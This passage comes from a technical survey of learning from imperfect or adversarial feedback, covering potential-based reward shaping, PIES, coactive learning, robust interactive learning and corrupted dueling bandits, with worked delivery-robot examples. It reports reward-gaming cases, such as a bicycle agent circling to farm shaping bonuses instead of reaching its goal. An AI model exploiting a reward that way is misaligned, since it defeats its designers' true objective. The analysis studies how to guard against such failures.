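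So the feedback may be only weakly related to the goal, but it has to point in the right direction every time. If the trainer's labels are backwards, the inequality fails for every positive α. Schmittle and colleagues note that α cannot be calculated in practice, so no one can check the inequality during training.

Even a well-meaning trainer can violate the inequality by being tolerant. When the trainer stays silent, the algorithm applies no penalty, so the inequality holds only if the robot's action was already the best one. In simulations, a small robot car drove through three houses, choosing among 64 short paths at each step. The trainers were programs that corrected the car only when the loss from its choice exceeded a set threshold. In one house, the car's true loss fell almost to zero with every kind of feedback. In the other two, it levelled off higher because the corrections stopped,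 which the researchers attribute to a threshold too high for those tasks. A stricter trainer had to give more corrections but got a path closer to the intended one.

They also added random noise to the trainer's judgements. The car still drove much as intended with a moderate amount, but with twice as much it followed its path and ignored the doors it was supposed to avoid. They did not test the method with human trainers, so it is unknown how often real corrections meet the condition.

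## Can bad advice be made harmless when the environment also gives a reward?

The two-world argument worked because the robot had only the feedback to learn from. Now suppose the delivery robot also receives its trustworthy reward of 10 each time it docks. The robot could learn the task without a trainer, so the trainer's only job is to speed up learning.

When the environment also gives a reward, bad advice can do two kinds of harm. Asymptotic harm means that the robot ends up with a worse policy than it would have found alone, however long it trains. Transient harm is the reward the robot loses on the way to a good policy, for example because the advice keeps sending it down the wrong corridor. Some methods rule out asymptotic harm, even if the trainer is hostile. Transient harm is harder to limit without giving up some of the benefit of good advice.

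### A loop that pays

The obvious way to use advice is to add it to the reward, as reward shaping does. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) show how this can go wrong. A bicycle can move forward or back along a row of positions that leads to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100, every other move loses 1, and there is no discounting. A trainer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 in total. The bicycle can repeat this forever and eventually collect more than 100, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

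This is another positive reward cycle. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Klassen's slides explain a paper of the same name, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which proves that potential-based shaping cannot change the best policy. The trainer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives the environment's reward plus

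$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential rises by 3 with each position along the bicycle's row, moving forward adds 3 to the reward and moving back subtracts 3. These changes cancel when the bicycle goes forward and back, so the total reward is −2, the same as without the trainer.

To prove that this works for any Φ, add up the discounted bonuses over T moves:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

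The potential of each state along the way appears twice, with a plus sign when the learner arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both carry the same discount, so they cancel and only the two ends remain. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) depends on where the learner started and not on what it did. So for every policy π,

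$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The bonuses shift the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies are also safe, because a policy that falls slightly short of the best with the bonuses falls short by the same amount without them.

Suppose a trainer wants the delivery robot to take the long corridor, and gives a potential of 20 to each of the corridor's three positions and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, the robot gets a bonus of 18 for entering the corridor, loses 2 on each of the next two moves, and loses 20 on the last move, into the dock. Discounted back to the junction, these add up to 18 − 1.8 − 1.62 − 14.58 = 0, so the long corridor is still worth 7.29 and the short one 9.

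The proof does not require Φ to be sensible, so the trainer can be careless, biased or hostile. This gives a worst-case guarantee about the true goal, as measured by the environment's reward, without needing a corruption budget. The guarantee covers any advice that a trainer can express as a potential. According to Ng and colleagues, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment.

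In tasks that end, the final state needs a potential of zero. If the dock had a potential of −20, the leftover term would be −16.2 for the short corridor and −13.1 for the long one. Taking the long corridor would then gain 3.1 in bonuses and lose only 1.71 in reward, so the robot would choose it.

The trainer may also change the potentials during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the bonuses still cancel if the learner calculates each one from the old state's potential at the time it leaves and the new state's potential at the time it arrives. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that software can easily break this pairing. Many learners store old moves and train on them again. If such a learner updates the potential for the arrival but keeps the old one for the departure, the bonuses no longer cancel.

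### The cost of a bad start

The theorem does not cover how long learning takes. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but takes its initial value estimates from Φ. This holds for learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. For them, advice amounts to a starting guess that experience gradually overwrites. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy. Klassen notes that when these values are used as the potential, the optimal values in the shaped task are all zero, which makes them easy to learn.

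A bad initial guess can lose the robot a lot of reward. In a simplified case, suppose the potentials make the long corridor look 100 better than it is, the robot's estimate for the short one is correct, and each trip removes a tenth of the remaining error. A robot that always picks the corridor that looks best takes the long one 39 times before the error falls below 1.71, losing about 67 in total. With an initial error of 10,000, it takes the long corridor 83 times. The total loss grows slowly with the size of the initial error, but it has no upper limit unless Φ is bounded.

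Undervaluing the short corridor by 100 is worse, because the robot can correct this error only by taking the short corridor, and it never will if it always picks what looks best. If it chooses at random on a tenth of its trips, it takes the short corridor about once in 20 trips. It then needs about 780 trips to correct the error, and loses nearly 1,270 on the detours among them. In both cases the best policy is unchanged, as the theorem guarantees, but a learner has to keep exploring to find it.

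### Advice about actions

A trainer often wants to recommend an action, which is awkward to do with potentials that depend only on the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials Φ(s, a) that also depend on the action. The bonus becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. In the discounted sum of these bonuses, the intermediate terms also cancel, but the remaining −Φ(s, a) differs between actions. To recover the best policy, the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back to its value estimates whenever it chooses an action.

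Such potentials are hard for a trainer to set by hand. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert who wants to encourage one action and gives it a potential of 1, with 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the bonus for taking that action is 0 − 1 = −1, which is a penalty. To turn it into a reward, the expert would also have to set potentials for whatever comes next, which requires knowing how the environment works.

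They proposed that the trainer give any reward function R†, such as +1 for every move to the right, and that the learner work out the potentials. Alongside its ordinary action values, the learner estimates a second set of values Φ, using −R† as the reward. Once these estimates have settled for the current policy, they satisfy, on average,

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\dagger}(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s',a')$$

Rearranging this shows that the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R†(s, a), so the learner receives the trainer's intended reward as a potential-based bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the initial potential Φ<sub>0</sub>(s, a) is left over. If Φ starts at zero, there is nothing to add back, and the learner can pick the action with the highest value.

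The experimental results looked good. On a 20 × 20 grid, the advice was to move right or down, towards the goal. A learner that added this advice directly to its reward got worse over time because it found a reward cycle. The learner with learned potentials reached the goal sooner than one without advice. In a second task, the learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, and the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

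| How the learner used the advice | Best discount factor for each method | Discount factor 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,122 | 3,122 |
| Added to the reward | 6,821 | 3,405 |
| Directly as the potential Φ | 3,963 | 66 |
| Through learned potentials | 9,181 | 5,228 |

The 66 steps in the third row show how much a sensible rule can hurt if the learner uses it in the wrong form. In a separate demonstration, *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues used a potential-based method to let people advise a Mario-playing agent while it learned.

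### Where the proof goes wrong

Both 2015 experiments used good advice, so they could not show whether bad advice does lasting harm. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) found that it does, and traced the problem to the claim about Φ<sub>0</sub>.

When the learner chooses an action at time t, what matters is the sum of the rewards from t onwards. The bonuses from t onwards cancel down to the potential at that moment, so

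$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi_t(s,a)$$

The 2015 proof added up the bonuses from time 0, so its Φ<sub>0</sub> is correct only for the learner's first decision. By later decisions, Φ has moved away from zero by different amounts for different actions. If Φ depended only on the state, the error would not matter, because every action's value would shift equally.

Suppose a trainer gives the delivery robot a reward of 3 for entering the long corridor and no other advice. Φ settles at −3 for that action and stays at 0 for the short corridor. The shaped values are then 7.29 + 3 = 10.29 for the long corridor and 9 for the short one, so the robot permanently takes the long one.

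Adding the trainer's 3 to the reward would give the same values, because once Φ has settled, −Φ is the discounted total of the trainer's rewards. The learner is therefore maximising the environment's reward plus the trainer's. This method made the bicycle ride back and forth. By this reasoning, the learner on the 20 × 20 grid should eventually have found a reward cycle too. It did not within 100 episodes, perhaps because Φ had not settled, or because the learner's step size, which shrank during training, had become too small.

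Behboudian and colleagues showed the failure on a 2 × 2 grid, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. A bad expert gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, moving away therefore earned as much as reaching it, and the learner could then collect more rewards. Over 50 runs, the learner using the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration at the start.

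The obvious repair is to add the current Φ<sub>t</sub>(s, a) back when choosing an action. The corrected learner found the best policy despite the bad expert. But when a good expert rewarded moves towards the goal, it was slower than a learner with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the learner's values contain bonuses from earlier potentials, while the correction uses the latest one. Suppose the value of a recommended action includes a bonus of 1, and Φ for that action has since reached −3. Adding Φ back makes the action look 2 worse than it would without advice. If the bonus and the correction matched exactly, they would cancel and the advice would have no effect.

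### Advice that fades out

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The learner estimates its action values Q from the environment's reward alone and estimates Φ separately, again from the negative of the trainer's reward. It combines the two only when it acts, by choosing the action that maximises

$$Q_t(s,a) - \xi_t\,\Phi_t(s,a)$$

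Since −Φ is the discounted total of the trainer's rewards, the second term favours actions that the trainer likes, including those that lead to praise later. The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the learner ignores the trainer. If the ordinary learner would find the best policy with enough exploration, this one will too, whatever the advice was.

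The constant C determines how long the trainer has influence. Suppose the delivery robot already knows that the short corridor is worth 9 and the long one 7.29, and a bad trainer's advice favours the long one by 3. The robot follows the advice as long as 3ξ is more than the difference of 1.71, which means ξ is above 0.57. With C = 5, the robot follows it for 3 trips and loses about 5 in reward. With C = 50, it loses about 38 over 22 trips, and with C = 500, about 368 over 215 trips.

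Good advice loses its influence on the same schedule. Suppose the robot's early estimates wrongly rate the long corridor 1.71 higher than the short one, and a good trainer favours the short one by 3. If those estimates don't change, the trainer's advice overrides the mistake for the same 3, 22 or 215 trips. A small C therefore limits the harm a bad trainer can do, but it also gives the robot little time to learn from a good one.

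Under PIES, bad advice can influence at most C episodes, however strong it is, while potential-based shaping has no such limit. PIES can still do some harm after the advice is gone, because the robot learned its values while behaving badly and may need time to correct them.

On the 2 × 2 grid, PIES found the best policy with the bad expert, and with the good expert it learned slightly faster than the unadvised learner. On the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task, where Behboudian and colleagues tested only good advice, PIES learned clearly faster than the unadvised learner. However, they chose C separately for each condition, based on how well the learner did. On the 2 × 2 grid, the best values were 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, the two ends of the range they tried. In practice, someone has to choose C before knowing whether the expert is good.

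*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule because the learner may waste samples on bad advice and may not use good advice for long enough. The alternative is to adjust the trainer's influence during learning, based on how useful the advice proves.

Even well-meant advice can cause temporary harm. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in a simple game without threats, the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning much worse. Adding reward shaping did not remove the conflict. In a separate block-stacking task, a learner that asked an expert for advice only when it was uncertain earned more reward than a learner without advice. These experiments do not bound the harm a bad expert could do.

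Theoretical results on when shaping makes a task easier to learn are limited and specific to particular methods, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026. The review also says that shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only when the learner adds the bonus to an existing task reward. RLHF usually has no separate task reward, so the guarantee usually does not apply to it.

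## How does learning from corrections degrade when some corrections are wrong?

A search engine, or a robot that tidies to its owner's taste, has no separate task reward either, but it can still have a guarantee about the trainer's true goal if the trainer corrects its output. Schmittle and colleagues' guarantee requires every correction to point in the right direction. Coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced, allows any correction, but its guarantee weakens as the slack ξ grows, where ξ is the amount by which a correction falls short of the assumed quality.

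### The preference perceptron

The algorithm assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of known features, U(x, y) = w\*·φ(x, y). Here x is the context, such as a search query, φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing output y, and w\* holds the user's weights, which the algorithm does not know. It starts with its own weights w at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Present the output y with the highest score w·φ(x, y).
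2. Receive the user's correction ȳ.
3. Add φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y) to w.

If the user moves recent articles up the list, the weight on recency rises. If the user changes nothing, the weights stay the same.

Let R be the greatest possible length of φ and ‖w\*‖ the length of the user's weights. After T rounds, for any α between 0 and 1,

$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

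Regret here is the loss in true utility. The first term is the loss from bad corrections, and the second is the loss from learning, which shrinks as T grows.

Suppose R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1, α is 0.5, T is 10,000, and 5% of the corrections have a slack of 1 while the rest have none. The learning term is then 0.04 and the error term is 0.10. After a million rounds, the learning term has fallen to 0.004, but the error term is still 0.10. The error term would go to zero only if the total slack grew more slowly than the number of rounds, for example because the user stopped making mistakes.

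The loss of 0.10 can occur. Suppose the only queries that matter make up 5% of the rounds and have two possible answers, worth +1 and −1, and the user mistakes the worse one for the better. The first time the algorithm presents the better answer, the user replaces it with the worse one. From then on, the algorithm presents the worse answer and the user leaves it unchanged. Each of these rounds loses 2. The correction should have gained half of that but gained nothing, so its slack is 1. The average regret is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The two-world argument shows that no algorithm can rule out this loss from the corrections alone.

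### Why the bound holds

The proof measures the learned weights in two ways, the first of which is their length. Each update adds a vector no longer than 2R. The presented output had the highest score under the current weights, so the inner product of the update with those weights is never positive. The weights' squared length therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds their length is at most 2R√T.

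The second measure is the inner product of the learned weights with w\*. Each update adds U(ȳ) − U(y), the utility that the correction gained, so after T rounds the inner product equals the total gain. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(U(\bar y_t)-U(y_t)\bigr)\;\le\;2R\,\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$$

Up to this point the proof holds for any corrections, even deliberately harmful ones. Only the last step uses the feedback model's assumption that each correction's gain is at least α times that round's regret, minus the slack. Substituting this and dividing by αT gives the bound. Corrections cannot keep making large gains forever, so if they recover a fixed share of each round's regret, the average regret has to shrink.

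With perfect corrections, the learning term cannot in general shrink faster than 1/√T. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct T queries that each depend on a different feature and have two possible answers. Whatever the algorithm answers, there is a user, with weights each of size 1/√T, who prefers the opposite answer every time. This user always returns the best answer, but each correction is useless for the next query. The average regret is 2/√T, which equals the upper bound when α, R and ‖w\*‖ are all 1.

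This construction needs a new feature in every round. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) showed that with a fixed number n of features and a trainer who reveals the best option after each prediction, the learner's total regret is at most of order n log T, which is far below √T for large T. If the trainer's choices fall short of the best by a total of Δ, the bound becomes n log T + √(Δ n log T), up to a constant factor.

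Because of the square root, this bound grows more slowly with the trainer's errors than the bound for coactive learning, where the error term is proportional to the total slack. However, Sakaue and colleagues compare the learner with the trainer's actual choices, including the bad ones. Comparing it with the best choices adds Δ to the bound, so if the trainer keeps making bad choices at a steady rate, the average loss again does not shrink to zero.

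### Slack depends on a number nobody knows

The preference perceptron does not use α, which Shivaswamy and Joachims describe purely as a tool for the analysis. The bound holds for every α at once, but the slack ξ changes with α. The table shows ξ/α, the amount one correction adds to the bound on total regret, for the earlier example of a proposal worth 4 to the user when the best output is worth 10.

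| Correction is worth | α = 1/6 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 (worse than the proposal) | 12 | 8 | 7 |

With a low α, weak improvements add nothing to the error term, but harmful corrections add more, and the learning term is also larger. Finding the α that gives the tightest bound, or calculating the slack for any α, requires the user's true utilities, so in practice nobody can evaluate the error term while the system is running.

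The journal version, *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), sets slack equal to α times the utility a proposal is missing, minus the utility the correction gains, so slack can be negative. If α = 1/2 and two proposals are each missing 14, a correction that gains 9 has a slack of −2 and cancels one that gains 5, which has a slack of 2. Good corrections can therefore make up for bad ones, but a correction can never gain more than the missing utility, so good corrections can offset less as the proposals improve.

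Good corrections can also offset random mistakes. If we settle for a bound on expected regret, a correction has to recover a share α of the missing utility only on average. Suppose a user returns the best output nine times in ten, and otherwise returns something worth 4 less than the proposal. If the proposal falls short of the best by 6, the average gain is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5. This is above the 3 that α = 1/2 requires, so there is no slack. But if the proposal is already the best, the user can only make it worse. The average gain is then −0.4, which is a slack of 0.4. In this example, slack appears only when the proposal falls short by less than 1.

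Noise may drive a learner away from a good solution it has already found. Raman, Joachims and colleagues (2013) found in *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* that existing coactive algorithms could be unstable and ineffective when feedback was noisy and biased. To address this, they perturbed the proposals that users see. They proved a bound on the method's average regret, and it did substantially better than earlier methods on benchmarks and in a user study on a live search engine.

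A correction that was right when the trainer gave it can also become wrong later. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes this problem for robots that store relative corrections and train on them repeatedly. "Further left" is relative to what the robot was doing at the time, so once the robot has moved left, training on the old correction pushes it too far. Such systems therefore often have to discard older feedback. The preference perceptron avoids this problem because it uses each correction only once, in the round it arrives.

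### How often clicks point the right way

Search users do not rewrite rankings, so the algorithm has to infer a correction from their clicks. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this inference with data from an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions. Students often rephrased their queries, averaging 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks per question. The researchers built each corrected ranking by putting everything the student had clicked, including results from later queries, at the top of the first query's results.

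Five other people then ranked the results by relevance. The researchers used these judgements to score the top ten results of each ranking, giving more weight to higher positions. The inferred ranking scored higher than the original in about 60% of cases and lower in about 10% (p < 0.0001). The other 30% were ties, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Excluding ties, about six in seven corrections improved the ranking.

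The researchers secretly reversed Google's top ten results for about a third of the students and swapped the top two for another third. The inferred corrections were accurate in these groups too. This matters because a learner's proposals start out bad and get better, so the method has to work at more than one level of quality.

The study supports the direction of the corrections but does not establish a value for α. It also used the judges' ranking in place of the student's own utility, which is reasonable for questions with a correct answer but less so for a search that depends on taste.

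Recent results on inferring feedback from chatbot users are more mixed. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 online workers as they read answers from language models. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification. Training on the content of these messages helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

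### Simulated users and real robots

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the preference perceptron with simulated users on two public datasets, one from the Yahoo search engine and one with a million film ratings by 6,040 people. To calculate regret, they needed a true utility for each query or film, so they fitted a weighted sum of features to the ratings and treated it as the truth.

When the simulated user's corrections satisfied the condition without slack, regret fell towards zero in both tasks. In the search task, the regret bound for α = 0.1 is ten times the bound for α = 1, but the measured difference in regret was much smaller. Corrections that are only required to recover at least a tenth of the missing utility (α = 0.1) often recover more.

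In a second test, the simulated users followed the original ratings, which no weighted sum of the features fits perfectly. Regret in the search task levelled off above zero, as the error term predicts. The users reported the ratings faithfully, so the slack came from the algorithm's assumption about the form of their utility. In both tasks, the perceptron had lower regret over most of the run than a ranking support vector machine, a standard method that the researchers retrained on all the corrections so far. In the search task, the perceptron took about 30 minutes to run and the support vector machine took 20 hours.

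*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) used the same update to teach two robots how to move objects, for example to keep a knife away from people. A user could correct the robot by picking a better movement from a list or by taking hold of its arm and shifting one point of its path, neither of which shows the robot the best movement.

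They compared their algorithm with one that treats every correction as the best possible movement. The table shows how well each method's top choice matched expert ratings, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Treats each correction as the best movement | 0.45 | 0.54 |
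| Hand-written rules, no learning | 0.57 | 0.44 |

On the checkout tasks, the second method did worse than hand-written rules. Jain and colleagues attribute this to its growing number of contradictory examples, since a movement that was an improvement in one round could be clearly worse than the correction in the next. The two learners also used different training procedures, so the wrong assumption may not explain the whole difference. In a small user study, five people trained the checkout robot in an average of 5.5 minutes per task.

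### Finding one exact answer

In coactive learning, a steady share of bad corrections can cause a permanent loss. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) describes a setting in which the learner can still find exactly what the trainer wants. The learner is looking for one fixed target, such as the correct order of ten items. It proposes a complete answer, and the trainer either accepts it or points out a mistake. Each response is correct with a probability p above 1/2, independently of the others. An incorrect response can be anything, including a deliberate attempt to mislead.

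The framework represents every possible answer as a point in a graph and every permitted correction as a link between two points. The only condition on the graph is that a correct response always lies on a shortest path from the proposal to the target. For example, if the trainer points out two neighbouring items in the wrong order, swapping them fixes that pair without changing the order of any other, so the result is always one step closer to the target.

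The learner starts by giving every candidate answer equal weight. It then proposes a candidate near the middle of the graph, chosen so that whatever correction the trainer makes, the candidates consistent with that correction hold at most half of the total weight. Such a candidate exists in every undirected graph. After the trainer responds, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by p if the candidate is consistent with the response and by 1 − p if it is not.

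If all responses are correct, the learner can discard every candidate that is inconsistent with a response. Each response removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so N candidates require at most log₂ N proposals. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, but 21 proposals are enough to find the correct one. A learner that only made the suggested swap each time could need 45.

With errors, the total weight still falls by at least half per round on average. The target's weight typically falls by a factor of only 2<sup>−H(p)</sup>, where

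$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the entropy of one response, a measure of its unpredictability. The target's share of the total therefore grows by a factor of about 2<sup>1−H(p)</sup> per round. It starts at 1/N, so it takes about log₂ N/(1 − H(p)) rounds to dominate. The full theorem says that the algorithm finds the target with probability at least 1 − δ, using an expected number of proposals of at most

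$$\frac{1-\delta}{1-H(p)}\log_2 N + o(\log N)+O\bigl(\log^2(1/\delta)\bigr)$$

For 1,024 candidates, log₂ N/(1 − H(p)) is 10 with a perfect trainer, about 19 at p = 0.9 and about 344 at p = 0.6. The factor 1 − δ lowers these figures slightly, but the remaining terms can matter a lot with this many candidates. Before it finishes, the algorithm proposes each surviving candidate repeatedly to see whether the trainer accepts it. With δ = 5%, checking one survivor takes about 14 more proposals at p = 0.9 and about 230 at p = 0.6.

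Errors slow this learner down but do not leave it with a wrong answer, because for every proposal the trainer is more likely to be right than wrong. The user who mistook the worse answer for the better one breaks this condition. The theorem also does not apply to a trainer who is right about 95% of the pairs in a ranking and always wrong about the rest, even though p averages 0.95. Proposing the same ranking to that trainer again produces the same mistake. The learner also needs a value for p to update its weights.

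The condition on the graph also excludes some natural kinds of correction. If a trainer may point out any two items in the wrong order, without implying anything about the items between them, no undirected graph satisfies it. The condition does hold for clicks. When a user skips three results and clicks the fourth, the learner infers that the fourth belongs above all three. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe give these longer moves a greater length in the graph.

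Computation is another obstacle, because a list of n items has n! possible orders. With perfect feedback, the learner can find a good proposal efficiently by drawing random orders that fit the responses. When some feedback is wrong, the responses may contradict one another. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that no efficient sampling method then works for every p unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Their proof uses values of p extremely close to 1, and they leave open whether sampling is feasible at ordinary error rates.

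The target may also change during learning, as when a user's taste shifts. *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning* (2022) covers an extension of the framework to this case.

### Corrections with a reason

A trainer can also explain a correction. In discriminative feature feedback, which Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, the learner labels one example at a time and justifies each label by pointing to an earlier example. Suppose it labels a dolphin "fish" because it has seen a halibut with that label. The trainer replies that the dolphin is a mammal and names a feature that distinguishes it from the halibut, such as gills, which only the halibut has.

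The feedback model assumes that the examples fall into m groups, each with a single label, and that any two groups with different labels can be separated by some feature. If the trainer always follows this model, the learner makes at most about m² mistakes, regardless of the number of features. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no algorithm can do better than order m².

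They also allowed up to k exceptions, which are examples where the label or the feature does not fit the groups. An exception can be a trainer's error or an awkward case such as a platypus. Like the corruption budget C for comparisons, k limits the total number of deviations but not when they occur.

Dasgupta and Sabato show that removing the exceptions by adding groups for them can turn a single group into more groups than there are features. Their algorithm instead keeps a list of rules and narrows a rule only when the trainer has named the same feature more often than exceptions alone could explain. This protects good rules, but the learner has to make the same mistake many times before it narrows a rule. If all the exceptions can involve the same feature, the bound on mistakes grows with the square of k.

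*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) reduced this to linear growth with a simpler method. The learner narrows a rule after every mistake and deletes any rule that has collected m features. A sound rule never collects that many, because each of the other m − 1 groups can contribute at most one feature. An exception can create one bad rule or spoil one good rule, so with k exceptions the learner creates at most m + k rules. Each rule accounts for at most about m mistakes, and Sabato's bound on the total is m(m − 1) + mk.

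| Exceptions (with 10 groups) | 2020 bound on mistakes | 2022 bound | 2022 bound if each label has only one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 20 | 6,330 | 290 | 300 |
| 40 | 20,550 | 490 | 420 |

The 2020 figures are for the worst case, in which all exceptions can involve the same feature. If each involves a different feature, the bound for 20 exceptions falls to 1,200. The newer method is also more practical because it does not require knowing k.

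One exception can still cause as many as ten mistakes here. In the last column, each exception causes at most six mistakes, regardless of the number of groups, because a label identifies the group and the learner can tell which rule to repair. This bound is on the expected number of mistakes, since the algorithm makes some random choices. Sabato leaves open whether a fixed bound per exception is possible when several groups share a label.

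When examples arrive at random and a fixed share ε of them are exceptions, the older bound on the mistake rate levels off at around m²ε, where m is the number of groups. With ten groups and 1% exceptions, the bound is 100%, which is no guarantee. The mistake rate of Sabato's algorithm for this setting approaches the exception rate, 1% in this example, after a number of examples that grows only polynomially.

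## What does a limited amount of corrupted comparison feedback cost?

Sabato's algorithm can bound its mistakes because the trainer breaks the feedback model only a limited number of times. Similarly, an adversary who can falsify at most C comparison answers in total can do only limited harm to the trainer's true goal.

The usual setting is a dueling bandit that runs for T rounds. The trainer's honest preferences stay fixed, so one option beats another with the same probability in every round, but an adversary may reverse some results before the learner sees them. The harm to the learner depends on whether it knows C and on what the adversary knows when it acts. A weak adversary must choose which results to falsify before the learner picks its pair, as an intruder does who tampers with a database overnight. A strong adversary sees the pair and the honest answer first, as a hostile labeller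 does. In both cases the learner chooses its comparisons as it goes, unlike a learner that trains on a fixed set of labels.

### A weak adversary and a short list of options

*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) studies a weak adversary and K options, and its algorithm does not require C as an input. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gives a simpler method that also does not require C and has a much better bound.

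Saha and Gaillard assume a Condorcet winner exists. The gap Δ<sub>k</sub> is the winner's probability of beating option k minus 1/2, and the regret of a round is the average gap of the two options the learner compared.

Their method runs two copies of an algorithm for ordinary bandits, in which a learner picks one option and sees its loss. Each copy picks one side of the duel and suffers a loss when its option is beaten. The expected dueling regret is then exactly the average of the two copies' regrets, so guarantees for ordinary bandits carry over. Each copy plays against an opponent that keeps learning, so it needs an algorithm that tolerates changing losses but still learns fast when one option is consistently best. Saha and Gaillard take one from earlier work by Zimmert and Seldin. With it, the expected regret is at most

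$$\sum_{k \neq \text{winner}} \frac{4\log T + 12}{\Delta_k} + 4\log T + \frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}} + \tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{K} + 8 + 2C$$

where Δ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest gap.

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes, and the trainer prefers the short corridor to the long one 90% of the time and to the mail room 60% of the time. The gaps above 50% are 0.4 and 0.1. Over a million rounds, the regret bound is about 917 + 2C, so a thousand falsified results (C = 1,000) raise it to about 2,917, or 0.003 per round. One C comes from converting regret against the observed results into regret against the trainer's honest ones. The other comes from falsified results shrinking the winner's apparent lead, which fast learning depends on.

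In the older bound, as Saha and Gaillard quote it, the corruption term is of order K²C/Δ<sub>min</sub>. For the three routes this is 90C instead of 2C, and for ten options with the same smallest gap it is 1,000C. They say that their algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T whenever C does, while the older algorithm's does so only if C grows more slowly than Δ<sub>min</sub>T/K². For a fixed set of options these two conditions are the same, so the improvement is in the factor multiplying C. With ten options, and ignoring constants, the older bound exceeds T once C passes 0.1% of T.

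The small factor of 2 depends on a definition of C that includes every falsified result of a duel with the winner, even if the learner never held that duel. To hide the best of ten options for one round, a weak adversary has to prepare false results for nine possible duels, and all nine can count towards C.

### A strong adversary and options with features

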